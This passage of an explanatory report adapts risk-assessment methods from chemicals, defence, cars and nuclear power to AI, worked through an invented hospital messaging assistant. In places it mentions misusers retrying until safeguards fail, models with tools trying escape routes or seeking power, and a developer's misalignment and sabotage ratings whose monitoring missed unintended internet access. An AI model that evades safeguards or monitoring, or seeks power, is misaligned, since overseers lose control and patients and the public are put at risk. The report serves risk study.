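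As a harder test, the group can take the latest incidents involving similar assistants every few months and count how many fit an existing row. If 17 out of 20 do, the other three show what kind of hazard the group tends to miss.

### Hazard records that software can read

The model's developer, the provider and the hospital group each know about different hazards, and they pass on what they know in long documents. Software security has a faster system. Publicly known vulnerabilities receive a number, called a CVE identifier, and suppliers can publish a small file in the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) format. A customer's software reads the file to determine whether a product is affected by a vulnerability, unaffected, fixed or still under investigation.

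The proposed Hazards Exposure eXchange (HEX) format would apply this idea to AI safety. Sidhpurwala and colleagues at Red Hat propose a related document, the hazard-aware system card, in which a developer would keep a running record of security and safety flaws and their fixes. The card would list an identifier for each safety hazard alongside the CVE identifiers. If the developer of the hospital's model found that one version tends to overlook the end of long messages, it could publish a record of the flaw. The hospital's software would match the record to H-001 and alert the owner the same day.

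Hazards are harder to standardise than vulnerabilities, though. A product either contains the vulnerable code or doesn't, but how often a model overlooks the end of a message depends on its instructions and on how people write. A developer that had tested only short messages could honestly mark its model as unaffected and be wrong about the hospital. A useful record would therefore have to include the test conditions and the measured rate as well as a status. It should also identify the test and the version tested, because developers who already copy the risk sections of their model cards could copy a machine-readable record just as easily.

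## Estimating exposure, and where physical models fail

Every row of the hazard log has a field for how often the hazard occurs. To fill it in, the hospital group has to know how often patients are exposed to the hazard. The chemical industry has the most developed method for estimating exposure. Parts of it suit AI well, but its assumptions about how harm reaches people often don't hold for language models.

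### The calculation for a chemical

REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, requires a safety assessment from companies that make or import at least 10 tonnes of a substance a year. If the substance is hazardous, the company must also estimate exposure for every use it supports. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) describes the steps in *Guidance on Information Requirements and Chemical Safety Assessment Part D* (2016).

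In an invented example, workers at a paint factory weigh out a powdered pigment. The supplier first describes how much powder the workers handle, how long and how often they handle it, and what protects them, which here is an extraction hood over the scales. It then uses measurements or a model to estimate how much powder is in the air they breathe. Without the hood, the air would contain 5 mg of powder per cubic metre. The hood removes 90% of it, leaving 0.5 mg per cubic metre.

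The supplier also needs a derived no-effect level, which people's exposure should not exceed. According to Chimica Oggi-Chemistry Today's *ECETOC report reviews information used to determine chemical exposure levels* (2021), this level usually comes from animal tests, with assessment factors used to extrapolate the results to people. *Technical Report 110*, from the industry-funded research centre ECETOC, reviews the main factors, which cover differences between species, differences among people, and the short duration of many tests. Suppose rats showed no effect at 50 mg per cubic metre. Leaving aside some smaller corrections, the supplier divides this figure by 2.5 for differences between rats and people, by 5 for differences among workers, and by 2 because the test was much shorter than a working life.

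no-effect level = 50 / (2.5 × 5 × 2) = 2 mg per cubic metre

ratio = exposure / no-effect level = 0.5 / 2 = 0.25

ECHA's *Guidance on Information Requirements and Chemical Safety Assessment Part E* (2016) treats the risk as controlled if the ratio is below 1 and the estimates behind it are robust. A ratio of 0.25 means that the workers breathe in a quarter of the amount the supplier considers safe, not that they have a 25% chance of harm. Without the hood, the ratio would be 2.5, and the supplier would have to refine its estimates, add protection or stop supporting the use.

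The supplier repeats the calculation for each group of people, each route into the body, and for brief peaks as well as long-term exposure. If the same worker also gets the powder on their skin, with a ratio of 0.30, the supplier adds the two ratios and gets 0.55. It sends the conditions of safe use to its customers with the safety data sheet. An employer whose practice doesn't match those conditions has to change the practice, ask the supplier to assess it, or inform ECHA of its own assessment showing that the practice is safe.

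Some substances, including certain carcinogens, have no known safe level. For these, suppliers can use an exposure level at which the risk is very low. ECHA suggests a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 100,000 for workers and 1 in a million for the general public as indications of what is tolerable.

One gap in the method, even for chemicals, is that it covers only normal operation. A separate law, the Seveso directive, deals with major accidents such as a burst tank. This limits the comparison with AI, because an AI system missing an emergency is more like a burst tank than everyday exposure to dust.

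REACH also mostly assesses substances one at a time. Five powders that affect the lungs in the same way could each have a ratio of 0.25 and pass, although their ratios add up to 1.25. The Brussels Times' *EU urged to tackle 'invisible' chemical risks with new regulatory factor* describes a proposal by a group of chemists to treat the limit as a "risk cup" that all the substances share, so that each of five could fill at most a fifth of it. The European Commission drew attention to the idea in August 2026, but National Law Review's *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* notes that EU law doesn't currently require such a factor, and that the Commission had already given up on a full revision of REACH. AI has the same gap. A patient might use the drafting assistant, a symptom checker and an automated appointment line on the same day, and each could have an acceptable rate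 of missed emergencies without anyone being responsible for adding up the rates.

### Seven assumptions, tested on AI

The ratio makes sense for the pigment because of several conditions, each of which AI can violate. People take in a measurable dose, a larger dose does more harm (often only above a threshold), and one worker's illness doesn't cause another's. Distance and containment reduce the hazard. The powder doesn't target particular people, it stays the same substance, and the employer knows who works near the scales.

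Exposure to a language model has no obvious unit equivalent to milligrams per cubic metre. Messages are easy to count, but the count is a poor measure of risk, since a user could get a thousand harmless replies about parking and then die from following one that gives the wrong dose of a blood thinner. Hours of conversation may be a better measure where harm builds up slowly, for instance if someone becomes emotionally dependent on a companion chatbot, but no regulator has set a no-effect level for them.

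More use doesn't reliably mean more harm either. Someone who wants instructions for a nerve agent needs one complete answer, and the next hundred add little. Carcinogens without a safe level are a better comparison than the pigment, because every contact carries a small chance of harm, but the units are easy to confuse. The hospital assistant handles 7.3 million messages a year, so 73 missed emergencies are one in 100,000 messages. ECHA's indicative cancer risk for workers is also one in 100,000, but over a lifetime rather than per message. An average patient who wrote ten messages a year for 50 years would have about a 1 in 200 chance of sending an emergency that both the assistant and the clinician missed.

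Whether failures are independent matters even more. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use their own assistant, and each assistant has an independent 1% chance of a bad month in which it overlooks most emergencies. In a typical month, about ten hospitals are affected, and almost never more than 25. If all 1,000 use the same model, and 1% of months bring a faulty version, the average is still ten. But in 99 months out of 100 no hospital is affected, and in the remaining month all 1,000 fail together, so none can take another's patients. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) counts such simultaneous failures among the ways the most capable models could cause intolerable harm.

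Dust thins out as it drifts away from its source, but a faulty AI update can harm a distant hospital as much as one near the developer. Containment can still work for a model on the developer's own servers, because the developer can switch it off. Once people have downloaded the model, nobody can recall all the copies. A model with access to tools can also try one escape route after another, whereas a gas only leaks through existing holes.

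A swindler can use a chatbot to find lonely pensioners and write to each of them personally, whereas the pigment reaches workers whether or not they have asthma. Misusers also deliberately look for safeguard failures. If a safeguard fails at random in one attempt out of 1,000, an ordinary user will probably never see it fail, but someone who keeps trying has a 95% chance of success within 3,000 attempts.

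1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.95

A determined person would do better still by learning from each refusal. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) extends this concern to the AI system itself. It starts from a method that nuclear and aerospace engineers use to estimate the probability of accidents. That method relies on known failure rates for individual parts, so Khlaaf's objection to FMEA applies to it too. The paper adds that an AI system could find and exploit ways of failing that its designers had never considered. The average time between past failures would then be a poor guide to the next month.

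Under REACH, ECHA requires suppliers to consider transformations of a substance that they know of or can foresee, such as when workers grind a solid into fine dust or when certain amines react with nitric oxide to form nitrosamines. Chemists can often predict such a reaction from the structure of the molecule, but no inspection of a new version of a language model can establish in advance that it still detects a mention of chest pain in the last line of a message.

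Finally, the employer has a list of the people who work near the scales, but the hospital's list of account holders omits people affected by someone else's use, such as a boy whose mother asks about his fever. Other systems have no list. A voice-cloning program, for example, can harm a man who has never heard of it if criminals use it to imitate his daughter and ask him for money.

### Where counting exposure works

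These difficulties shrink when a system does a single job in a known setting. The operator can then choose a unit of exposure, measure the failure rate per unit, and multiply it by the number of units.

| Invented system | Unit of exposure | What the unit leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless shuttle on a fixed route | Miles driven | Weather, traffic, and how many people are nearby |
| Program that looks for fractures in X-rays | Patients examined | How many of them have a fracture |
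| Software that adjusts insulin doses | Days of treatment | Illness, travel and other breaks in a patient's routine |
| Controller for a hospital's ventilation | Hours run | Faults that occur only when it starts up |

If the shuttle has two collisions per million miles and covers 50,000 miles a year, the operator can expect 0.1 collisions a year, or one in ten years. A second shuttle on the same route doubles the expected number. Sending a shuttle through a busy market would change the rate per mile too, so the operator could not just scale the number by mileage. Carmakers also use exposure to driving situations as a factor when they grade hazards.

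A good unit of exposure is an opportunity for failure. Suppose the X-ray program misses 4% of fractures, and a hospital examines 200 patients a week, 30 of whom have a fracture. The hospital can expect 1.2 misses a week. If it then adds routine checks for 400 athletes a week, six of whom have a fracture, the number of patients triples but the expected misses rise only to 1.44. An estimate based on the total number of patients would be 3.6.

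The hospital assistant is limited enough for this approach because it has one job and the portal counts its messages. The right unit of exposure is a message that describes an emergency, rather than any message.

The group could also borrow REACH's division of labour, which can be applied without a dose. A provider could state the conditions in which it has shown the assistant to be safe, for example that clinicians have at least a minute for each draft. A hospital that allows only 30 seconds would have to change its rota, ask the provider to test the assistant under those conditions, or produce its own evidence.

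### Formulas with exposure as a factor

Some researchers keep exposure in the analysis of AI risk but give up the idea of a dose. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, use this formula:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

"Hazard" here means how severe and how common the source of danger is, and "vulnerability" means how easily it can damage whatever it reaches. In their example of a chemical plant that might leak, the owner can use less dangerous chemicals (less hazard), build far from towns (less exposure) or give workers protective clothing (less vulnerability). They also propose dividing the product of these three factors by the ability to cope, meaning how well people can deal with and recover from an accident.

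The formula helps identify safeguards. For the hospital assistant, a model that overlooks fewer emergencies reduces the hazard. A notice above the message box telling patients with chest pain to call an ambulance reduces exposure, because fewer emergencies reach the assistant. Patients who live alone or have a weak heart are more vulnerable, so their messages could go to a clinician first. A nurse who phones patients the next day improves the ability to cope. A team that considered only the model's error rate could easily miss the last three safeguards.

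The formula can also account for intent, which a dose of pigment lacks. Hendrycks and Mazeika define a threat as a hazard with intent to exploit a vulnerability, which covers both the swindler and the misuser.

But nobody can calculate risk with this equation. Hendrycks and Mazeika call it notional and explain that the multiplication sign only indicates that the factors interact. Without units, the equation can't show whether the risk is below a limit or whether halving exposure would halve it. The factors also aren't clearly separated. For car crashes, they count choosing less dangerous roads as reducing exposure, although it could equally count as reducing the hazard. And if the ability to cope is zero, as they suggest it might be after people lose control of a very capable AI, the risk becomes infinite whatever the other factors are. This reflects how seriously they take the outcome, but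 it makes the equation useless for comparing two ways of preventing it.

Lawyers have adapted a similar scheme from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. In the IPCC's scheme, the risk from a flood depends on the flood itself, what lies in its path, how easily the water damages it, and how people respond. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for the EU AI Act. There, the likelihood of harm depends on the drivers of the hazard and the measures against them, while the severity depends on how intense the hazard is, what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable the exposed people or things are. The assessor then weighs the resulting risk against the benefits of using the system.

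One example is software that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime. The hazards include opaque software and poor training data. Ethnicity, poverty and lack of education make people more vulnerable to its errors, and responses include supervising how courts use it. The things exposed to the hazards are legal principles, such as equality and the right to a defence.

This captures harms that have no physical dose. It also addresses a weakness in the AI Act, which classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their intended use. Ferrigno and colleagues argue that such a fixed classification can be too strict or too lenient because it can't account for how the risk factors combine in a particular setting.

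The drawback is that exposure is no longer a count, so the example doesn't distinguish a court that uses the software for 50 defendants a year from one that uses it for 50,000. The chapter also uses the term inconsistently. It first defines exposure as what the hazard might affect, then illustrates it with adverse effects on legal principles, and later describes the exposed asset as the AI system and its applications. Two assessors who followed the chapter carefully could therefore enter entirely different things in the exposure field.

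For the hospital group, formulas like these are best as prompts for a discussion of safeguards. They can't replace the count of messages.

### Counting uses without reading every message

Use counts are the most direct substitute for a dose. In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a report for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Pratt and Tanjaya list figures that developers could publish: use by country, by sector and by purpose, total time spent in conversations, and the applications that other companies built on their models. They found little evidence that providers share such figures, though they regard Anthropic's publications as an early example to build on. They also found little sign that anybody tracks or shares the use of models that anyone can download.

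Overall traffic is a poor substitute for counts of specific uses. Pratt and Tanjaya report that web pages related to ChatGPT had over three billion views in January 2025, but that number doesn't show how many people asked about chest pain. They suggest that companies running applications are well placed to collect such details and that model providers are better placed to combine and publish them. The hospital group can count its own messages, but it would need the provider's help to learn whether other hospitals had seen the same failure.

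Finding out what people use a system for normally means reading their messages, which raises a privacy problem. Software can do the reading instead, and Pratt and Tanjaya mention one tool for this, Anthropic's Clio. In this kind of analysis, a language model writes a short summary of each conversation, leaving out personal details. Other software groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title, such as "questions about repeat prescriptions". Analysts see the titles and sizes of the groups but not the conversations.

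The software also discards groups that are too small. This is a sensible way to protect individuals' privacy, but it can hide the most dangerous uses, which can be the rarest. If only three people in a million ask how to culture a pathogen, their conversations may never appear in the results. Finding such conversations requires a separate search for specific dangers, under stricter rules on who may see the matches.

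Automated counts also need correcting for errors. Suppose the hospital group uses a program that recognises 90% of emergencies and wrongly flags 1% of other messages. On a typical day it flags 90 of the 100 emergencies and 199 of the 19,900 other messages. The total of 289 would suggest almost three times as many emergencies as there are. If the group knows both error rates, it can recover the true share from the share of messages flagged, which is 289 / 20,000 = 1.445%:

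true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

(0.01445 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.005

That gives the 0.5% again, but a small error in the assumed false alarm rate changes the estimate a lot. If the real rate were 1.2% and the group still used 1%, it would estimate about 145 emergencies a day instead of 100. Clinicians therefore still have to read a random sample, and it has to be large. If they read 2,000 messages and found 10 emergencies, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 180 a day.

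### The arithmetic of rare failures

If a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, then N uses lead to N × p failures on average. The chance of at least one failure, provided the failures are independent, is

1 − (1 − p)^N

The table applies this to a system that fails once in a million uses.

| Uses a day | Expected failures a day | Chance of at least one that day |
|---|---|---|
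| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 20,000 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

At the same reliability of one failure per million uses, a small clinic with 1,000 uses a day would see a failure about once in three years, while a service with 10 million uses a day would see about ten every day.

Hendrycks and Mazeika express reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds 90% of the time has one nine and one that succeeds 99.99% of the time has four. For values in between, with s as the probability of success, the formula is

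k = −log₁₀(1 − s)

Each extra nine makes failures ten times rarer. The hospital assistant recognises 98% of emergencies, or 1.7 nines, and the clinician recognises 90%, or one nine. When two safeguards fail independently, their nines add up, here to 2.7, so both fail in 0.2% of emergencies. Nines don't account for exposure, however. If a service with six nines grows from a million uses a day to 10 million, it harms ten times as many people, which cancels the benefit of one nine.

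Ordinary tests reveal little about failures this rare. If the true rate is one in a million, a test of 10,000 prompts has a 99% chance of finding nothing. After n independent tests without a failure, a common statistical rule of thumb puts the true rate below 3 / n, with 95% confidence. A test of 10,000 prompts with no failures therefore supports a rate below 3 in 10,000, which would still allow up to 3,000 failures a day at 10 million daily uses. To support a claim of one in a million, a developer would need about three million tests without a failure, on prompts that resemble real use.

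In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test prompt was to lead to the unwanted behaviour, even if that probability was tiny, rather than recording only whether the behaviour occurred. The highest probabilities grew predictably as the team added prompts, so they could extend the trend from a limited test to the much larger number of prompts that a model receives after release.

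Suppose the worst of 100 prompts produces a harmful answer once in 100,000 tries, the worst of 1,000 once in 10,000, and the worst of 10,000 once in 1,000. If the pattern continued, the worst of a million prompts would do so once in 10 tries. A plain test of a few thousand prompts would very likely have shown no harmful answers.

Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts for several behaviours, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis and attempts by a model to gain power. The forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as the researchers had used to make them. Forecasting improves on counting failures because it gives a warning before the first failure. However, it depends on real prompts coming from much the same mixture as the test prompts. That mixture changes quickly when misusers share a successful trick or a hospital opens its portal to children.

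Where there is no comparable test data, analysts have to rely partly on judgement. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, for instance by factors of ten, and recording the evidence and assumptions next to each estimate. A band such as "between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 a year" is less precise than a single figure and easier to defend. Raman and colleagues are more sceptical about estimates for rare or unprecedented catastrophes. They warn that these involve debatable assumptions and may yield a range too wide to show whether a risk is above or below a limit. The group has better options for the hospital assistant, because its emergencies occur every day and clinicians can count them.

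### How the hospital group arrives at 73 a year

The calculation is a chain of rates, each of which applies only to what the previous step has left.

| Step | Calculation | Result | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | Portal's count | 20,000 a day | The portal counts every message once |
| Emergencies | 20,000 × 0.005 | 100 a day | The sample that clinicians read resembles all messages |
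| Missed by the assistant | 100 × 0.02 | 2 a day | The emergencies in the test resemble real ones |
| Missed by the clinician too | 2 × 0.10 | 0.2 a day | Clinicians catch real misses as often as those in the trial |
| Whole year | 0.2 × 365 | 73 a year | The rates stay the same all year |

Multiplying by the clinicians' 10% rate assumes independence only if the group measured that rate on planted errors. Planted errors may be easier to spot than the assistant's real misses.

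The effect of this assumption can be large. Suppose clinicians catch 95% of obvious misses but only 45% of subtle ones. In a trial where nine out of ten planted errors were obvious, they would catch 90% overall:

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90

If half of the assistant's real misses are subtle, clinicians catch only 70% of its misses overall. That leaves 0.6 uncaught a day, or 219 a year, which is three times the group's figure even though its arithmetic is correct. To avoid this underestimate, the group should collect emergencies that the assistant has actually missed and mix those drafts into the clinicians' normal work, with someone ready to stop a bad reply from being sent.

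The yearly average holds whether or not missed emergencies are independent of one another, but any estimate of how much the number varies around that average depends on independence. If misses are independent, about 18% of days have at least one that the clinician also misses, and 19 years out of 20 have between roughly 56 and 90. A shared fault would produce a very different pattern. Suppose a faulty update makes the assistant leave out emergency advice, and the group takes a week to notice. The assistant then misses all 100 emergencies a day. Even if clinicians still catch 90%, they miss ten a day, or 70 in a week, almost as many as in a normal year.

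The precision of the figure also depends on the size of the tests. If the 2% comes from 20 misses in a test with 1,000 emergencies, the true rate could plausibly be between 1.3% and 3.1%. If the clinicians' 90% comes from 100 planted errors, the true rate could be between about 83% and 94%. The yearly figure would be around 26 with both rates at their best and close to 200 with both at their worst. Neither extreme is likely, but the group should print a range next to the 73 and state how it measured each rate.

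Finally, the 73 are messages, not people. A frightened patient may write three times in an hour, and if all three messages are mishandled, the calculation counts them as three missed emergencies. The group can correct for this by combining messages from the same account on the same day, but this method can't correct for patients who gave up on the portal after a bad reply.

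## Grading the hazards

Row H-001 of the hospital group's hazard log, on missed emergencies, still has an empty grade field. A grade places the risk from a hazard on a short scale. Teams use it to decide what to fix first and, often, how senior someone must be to accept the remaining risk. Engineers in older fields usually read the grade off a table, while developers of the most capable AI models tend to give it in words, such as "low".

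### The severity-by-likelihood matrix

The best-known table comes from MIL-STD-882E, the US Defense Department's 2012 standard for system safety. A hazard is catastrophic (category 1) if it could kill someone, disable them totally and permanently, or cost at least $10 million. It is critical (2) if it could cause a permanent partial disability, put three or more people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. A marginal hazard (3) could cause lost working days or cost at least $100,000, and a negligible one (4) could do only less damage than that. The standard divides likelihood into five levels and suggests the ranges below.

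| Likelihood over the system's life | Catastrophic (1) | Critical (2) | Marginal (3) | Negligible (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, frequent: 10% or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B, probable: 1% to 10% | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C, occasional: 0.1% to 1% | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D, remote: one in a million to 0.1% | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E, improbable: less than one in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

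A hazard with a 0.5% chance of killing someone is therefore rated 1C, which is a high risk. In US military programmes, a programme manager can accept a medium risk, but only the service's top acquisition official can accept a high one.

Past data rarely give a usable failure probability for software, so the standard has a separate scheme that replaces likelihood with the amount of control the software has over the hazard. Software that acts alone gets the strictest category, and software that only informs a person gets a milder one. The resulting grade determines how rigorously developers must design and test the software. The hospital assistant would get a milder category because a clinician approves its drafts, but if clinicians approve them unread, the assistant in effect acts alone.

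### Integrity levels for cars

ISO 26262, a standard carmakers use for electronic systems in road vehicles, grades each hazard on three scales. Severity runs from 1 (light or moderate injuries) to 3 (injuries that people may not survive). Exposure, graded from 1 to 4, is how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would matter. A 2 means less than 1% of driving time, and a 4 means more than 10%. Controllability is 1 if at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, 2 if at least 90% could, and 3 if fewer could.

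The official table gives the same result as adding the three scores. A total of 10 gives Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) D, the strictest level; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough. Complete loss of the brakes in normal traffic scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10. The total leaves out how often the brakes fail, because the level sets how much effort the manufacturer must put into preventing the failure.

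Nobody applies ISO 26262 to patients' messages, but doing so shows how a small change near a threshold can change a hazard's level. A missed heart attack has a severity of 3. Emergencies make up 0.5% of messages, which gives an exposure of 2, and clinicians catch 90% of the misses, which gives a controllability of 2. These add up to 7, which is level A. If clinicians caught only 89%, controllability would be 3 and the hazard would be level B.

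### Two versions for AI

Khlaaf keeps the letters and numbers of the military matrix in her hazard risk index but rewrites the severity categories for AI. Her critical category includes manipulation, radicalisation and discrimination that may lead to mental or physical harm, as well as consequential errors that affect many people. If such errors affect only a few people, the hazard is one category lower. In one of her examples, a language model writes text that disproportionately harms some groups. She rates this hazard as critical and occasional, or 2C. The team adds safeguards and regrades each hazard until no undesirable risk remains.

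Her index extends grading to harms that the military standard doesn't cover, but it doesn't sort the 20 cells into acceptable and unacceptable ones, so a team that grades a hazard 2B has to decide for itself what to do. Her "occasional" also covers everything from one in 1,000 to one in ten, which is as wide as two of the military levels. Severity is open to interpretation too. She rates the skin cancer classifier's failure on darker skin as critical, although a missed melanoma can kill and her catastrophic category includes death.

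NVIDIA, the chipmaker, which also develops AI models, uses a risk score from 1 to 64. Multiplying three ratings of 1 to 4 gives this range, but only 16 different scores are possible, with none between 48 and 64. Ratings of 4, 4 and 1 give the same score as 4, 2 and 2. Multiplication also treats a 4 as twice as much as a 2, even if the rater only meant "somewhat more".

Critics object more fundamentally that the inputs to NVIDIA's score don't come from any model of how harm arises. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that estimates can't give a comprehensive picture of risk without scenarios, which are step-by-step accounts of how a hazard leads to harm. Without a scenario, two assessors could both rate a likelihood as 3 while one is thinking of an attempted cyberattack and the other of a successful one.

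### What is wrong with risk matrices

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox set out the standard criticisms in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). One is poor resolution. The military matrix gives the same grade, 1D, to a one-in-a-million chance of death and a chance of nearly one in 1,000. Cox calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

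Matrices can also rank hazards in the wrong order. Suppose one fault has a 0.9% chance of causing $9 million of damage, and another has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 million. The first has the higher expected loss, $81,000 compared with $10,000, but it gets the lower grade, 2C (serious) rather than 1C (high). Cox showed that if severe hazards tend to be rare and mild ones frequent, as is common, a matrix can do worse than picking at random. He added that grades are a poor guide to spending a safety budget because they leave out the cost of a remedy. He also noted that different people can grade the same hazard differently.

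Defenders reply that matrices are for sorting a long list quickly, so that the team can then study the worst entries properly. They can also dispute the second criticism, because the ranking in the example is wrong only if the decision-maker cares about expected loss alone. An organisation that would go bankrupt if it lost $10 million may have good reason to give that loss more weight. Cox also gave rules for designing a matrix that avoids the worst reversals.

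These replies justify using a matrix to plan the work, but not as the only evidence that a risk is acceptable, especially when the team already has a count. The hospital group should put its count of 73 a year next to the grade in the log.

### Capability thresholds and risk tiers

Developers of frontier models more often grade the model than the hazard. They define a capability threshold, such as the ability to help a beginner make a known biological weapon, and commit to certain safeguards once a model reaches it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how this should work. The developer first states its risk tolerance, the probability and severity of harm it is prepared to accept. It then sets thresholds in pairs, so that if a measure of risk reaches one value, a measure of the safeguards has to reach another. For example,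 if a model answers 60% of a set of expert questions on pathogens, filters must block 99.9% of such requests. The developer has to use risk modelling to show why each pair keeps the remaining risk within its tolerance, and it pauses if it can't achieve the required value for the safeguards.

In practice, the risk tolerance is usually missing. Stelling and colleagues found that the thresholds in 12 developers' frameworks often rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A developer then decides how much risk is acceptable when it chooses safeguards, and outsiders have no stated limit to check that decision against.

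Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is more specific. A model reaches it if automation doubles the pace of AI progress from what it was before AI contributed. This is hard to observe directly, so the company also uses an internal test of how many of its past technical problems a model can diagnose. According to thezvi, an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. The gap is easy to understand, but it depends on Anthropic's estimate of the score such a model would get.

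Tests can also stop being informative just when a developer needs them. Axios reports that Anthropic acknowledged being less confident about Model 2 than about earlier models because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. OpenAI had a related problem with its model Astra in August 2026. It couldn't rule out that Astra had reached its "critical" level for cyberattacks, so it slowed the release, which was more cautious than waiting for proof. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached that level.

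The EU's Code of Practice calls its thresholds systemic risk tiers. A company that signs the Code must define measurable tiers for each risk, but it decides where to set them. The tiers must refer to the model's capabilities and may also refer to its tendencies or to estimates of the risk. The model must not have reached at least one of the tiers, so the company always has to state in advance what would concern it. The company must also leave a safety margin, and can use other criteria where tiers are unsuitable.

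Touzet and colleagues object to treating any such threshold as a measure of risk. A capability is a source of risk, and its score is one of several inputs to a risk model. Other inputs include who would misuse the capability, against whom, and what obstacles they would face. The hospital assistant's 2% miss rate is also only one input to the figure of 73 a year.

### What the word "low" tells a reader

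Anthropic also gives an overall verdict in words. In February 2026 it rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". In April it rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for previous models. In August it raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

The August report defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm to expect from misaligned behaviour after safeguards, and splits it into terms:

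total risk = risk through the eight listed pathways + risk through other pathways + risk from misalignment that someone engineered on purpose

It then splits the first term by kind of misalignment, and multiplies three factors for each kind:

probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Share not prevented |
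|---|---|---|---|
| Known from observed behaviour | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, in a wide range of situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, only in particular situations | Low, for probability and harm together | (rated with probability) | Low |

From these ratings Anthropic concluded that the risk through the listed pathways was very low, but it settled on "low" because the incidents had made it less certain. As thezvi points out, the total could hardly have been lower, since Anthropic had already rated engineered misalignment as low and a sum of risks can't be smaller than one of its parts.

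The split lets a critic challenge each factor separately. Thezvi doubts the last one, the share of harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic overlooked unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs until it reviewed past tests. The second stage of the company's internal monitoring reduces false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it also discarded most of the genuine alarms.

Several of the factors also rely on the same assumption, that monitoring would reveal any misbehaviour. If that is false, the probability of unknown misalignment and the share of harm not prevented both rise, so multiplying them as if they were independent would understate the risk.

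Verbal ratings can't be multiplied like numbers. If "low" meant anything from 1% to 10%, the product of two low factors could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%. Anthropic doesn't define the boundaries between "very low", "low" and "medium". Thezvi calls the conclusion "kind of vibey" for this reason and would lean towards "medium" on the same evidence.

A reader can infer from the August rating that Anthropic had become less confident, and why. The rating doesn't show how much the risk had grown, or whether the models had become more dangerous or Anthropic had learned something new about existing models. The date of the change is also unclear. Anthropic wrote in the June system card for Mythos 5 that its assessment of alignment risk "remains that risk is low", two months before it announced the rise from "very low".

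The ratings also differ slightly in what they cover. Anthropic called this part of its February Risk Report "sabotage", and its report on Opus 4.6 from the same month included honest mistakes in high-stakes situations. The August report excludes honest mistakes. By that measure, the August grade is higher even though it covers less.

An outside check of a verbal rating can also be inconclusive. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers another "very low" rating from February, for catastrophic risk from models that automate research. Even with access to unpublished material, METR didn't think the report adequately supported the rating. METR was judging the report's argument, so the risk itself could still have been very low.

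Anthropic could make its verbal ratings more informative by attaching numerical ranges to them. The UK government does this in its National Risk Register, which plots threats from pandemics to cyberattacks on a matrix with defined likelihood bands. Touzet and colleagues call this approach semi-quantitative. With ranges, readers could tell how much a rating had changed and, over the years, whether the ratings had been about right, though Anthropic's estimates would be no more accurate.

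### Putting numbers on the path to harm

Nuclear engineers go further with probabilistic risk assessment. They start from an event such as a burst pipe, list the barriers that should contain it, and draw a tree that branches on whether each barrier works or fails. They multiply the probabilities along each path to get the probability of the outcome at its end. The inputs are the frequency of the first event, the failure rate of each barrier, the ways barriers can fail together, and the consequences at the end of each path.

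Wisakanto and colleagues' version for AI starts from the system rather than from a failed part. Analysts list the system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and permissions, and the areas of life it could affect. They trace paths forwards from these to possible harms and backwards from harms to their possible causes, then place each path in a broad band.

Touzet and colleagues likewise combine scenarios with estimates. An invented example shows where a capability score would fit. Suppose criminals make 200 serious attempts a year to break into hospital networks, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $5 million. A new AI model raises the success rate to 3% for the half of the attackers who use it.

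200 × 0.5 × (0.03 − 0.02) = 1 extra success a year, or $5 million

The developer's hacking tests are relevant only to the rise in the success rate from 2% to 3%, and only indirectly, because they don't include a hospital's defenders. If experts' estimates of the new success rate range from 2.2% to 6%, the estimate of extra successes ranges from 0.2 to 4 a year, a twentyfold difference.

The usual objection to such models is that the likelihoods for AI are mostly expert judgement, and multiplying guesses gives a number that looks more scientific than it is. Touzet and colleagues accept that data are sparse, that extreme outcomes matter a great deal, and that the field changes quickly. They recommend structured interviews with experts whose past forecasts have been checked, estimates stated as ranges, simulations that carry those ranges through to the result, and methods that account for steps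 that tend to fail together.

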